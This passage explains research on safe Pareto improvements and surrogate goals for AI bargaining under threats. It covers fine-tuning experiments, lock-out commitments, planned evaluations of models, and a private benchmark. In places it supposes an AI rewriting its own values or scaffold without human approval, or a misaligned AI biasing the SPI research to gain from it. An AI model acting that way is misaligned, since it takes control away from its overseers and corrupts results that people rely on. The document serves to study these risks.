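Nobody played the threatener in this study. The results show that some agents can respond almost equally to both kinds of threat, but Alice's decision to switch to the surrogate would also depend on her costs and on what she believes about the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which other agents try to extract resources using each kind of threat.

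The models are also old. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper came out, and the models they name date from 2023 and early 2024. Payne's nuclear crisis games used much newer ones, including GPT-5.2. Newer models should be better at detecting and translating threats, but they may be more or less willing to give in, so repeating the experiment with them would also require measuring their default behavior again.

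The scenarios make translation fairly easy. David's story mentions the rumours and their cost before ScamCo makes any threat, so the model has a specific threat to substitute for the burning. If Alice only tells Bob's agent that she will burn $100, the agent has to work out what she would otherwise have threatened. If it overestimates the harm of that threat, it will give in too often, and if it underestimates the harm, she will have a reason to make an ordinary threat.

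Real agents can also do more than give in or refuse. David could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. Paying for the campaign anyway would waste his money. Leaving it out might make the two threats unequal, since he could partly defend himself against rumours. The scaffold would also need another step to translate the agent's response back to fit the threat ScamCo actually made. Otherwise, an agent that decided to call the police might report a threat to spread rumours that ScamCo never made.

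### Commitments that rule out a surrogate goal

Even if these methods work, a developer or an AI may have ruled out a surrogate goal before anyone tries to install one. DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen for SPIs in general. In implementation lock-out, an early decision prevents later agents from using an SPI. In incentive lock-out, they can still use one, but an earlier decision has removed someone's reason to agree to it.

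The rule described earlier, against changing an AI's values without human approval, is an example of implementation lock-out. DiGiovanni thinks an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans would add minimal risk. That may be optimistic, because the AI would have to judge, unchecked, whether a change in its values really was a surrogate goal. The scaffold might avoid the problem, since it changes how the agent responds to threats without changing the model. But a strict developer might also forbid an AI to rewrite its own scaffold.

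Training a model never to give in to threats could also cause trouble. A developer might do this to protect users from extortion, without thinking of it as a bargaining commitment. But it would settle how the agent responds to threats before the agent had a surrogate goal, and Oesterheld and Baumann recommend adopting the surrogate goal first.

DiGiovanni plans to collect such scenarios and turn them into a checklist that developers and AIs could consult before making commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk also wants to persuade technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, for instance by including good explanations of them in training data. A checklist would help less if the main danger were a commitment race, since an AI that thinks it must commit immediately may not consult it.

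### Testing current models for these mistakes

The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs. One set of tests would check for behaviour such as endorsing an irreversible demand, perhaps because the user asked for one, or failing to suggest an SPI when the situation clearly calls for one.

Other tests measure understanding and reasoning. A model might misidentify an SPI even after reading the definition, or reject one because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. It might also be too confident about questions on which experts disagree. In a high-stakes decision, it might commit without looking into SPIs, even with enough time and the right tools to do so.

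The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. Later tests might use existing simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for looking after their own populations as well as for military success. The researchers also want to see whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improve its behaviour. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for the first tests and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad.

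That standard matters because refusing an SPI can be reasonable. In the caravan example, bandits who expect the merchant to exploit an SPI do better by keeping their weapons. A test that penalised every refusal would mark some good reasoning as a mistake. DiGiovanni wants to look for narrow failures of competence rather than change how models bargain in general. Broader changes could backfire, for example by making models so cautious about commitments that they delay the ones an SPI needs.

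In the online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves, and how tests on current models could predict what those AIs would do. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and asked why that approach would work especially badly here. The agenda is more cautious, acknowledging that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and that the results may not carry over to future models. If the tests prove uninformative, DiGiovanni would put more effort into the theory and into preparing AIs to help with it.

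### Letting AIs do some of the research

Many of the open questions about SPIs are theoretical, and DiGiovanni hopes to hand some of them to AI research assistants. One is how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use an SPI. Another is whether the views of early AIs and their developers will shape those of later systems, even if nobody deliberately locks the early views in.

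When the agenda came out in April 2026, DiGiovanni's impression was that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, but could help with some tasks. DiGiovanni thought the range of these tasks might soon grow quickly. It may be harder to know when to trust the models' answers. A computer can check a formal proof, but it is much harder to check whether the proof's assumptions describe real bargaining. Lukas Finnveden found a gap in the argument for the more elaborate renegotiation programs, which shows how easily people can miss this kind of mistake.

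The Center on Long-Term Risk is therefore building a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for tracking what models can do. Some tasks ask a model to spot where a long document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". Others ask it to separate serious objections from ones that only sound plausible, or to find and fix errors in theoretical claims. Some tasks use the researchers' unpublished results, so that a model cannot just repeat an answer it has read.

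The researchers plan to keep the benchmark private for now. If AI companies trained models on it, the models might get better at conceptual reasoning in general, which could have harmful uses as well as good ones. DiGiovanni is less worried that a misaligned AI would sabotage the research, because SPIs are meant to benefit every party and the AI might be one of them. This argument is weaker for research on who should commit first or which SPI to choose, where an AI could gain by biasing the answer.
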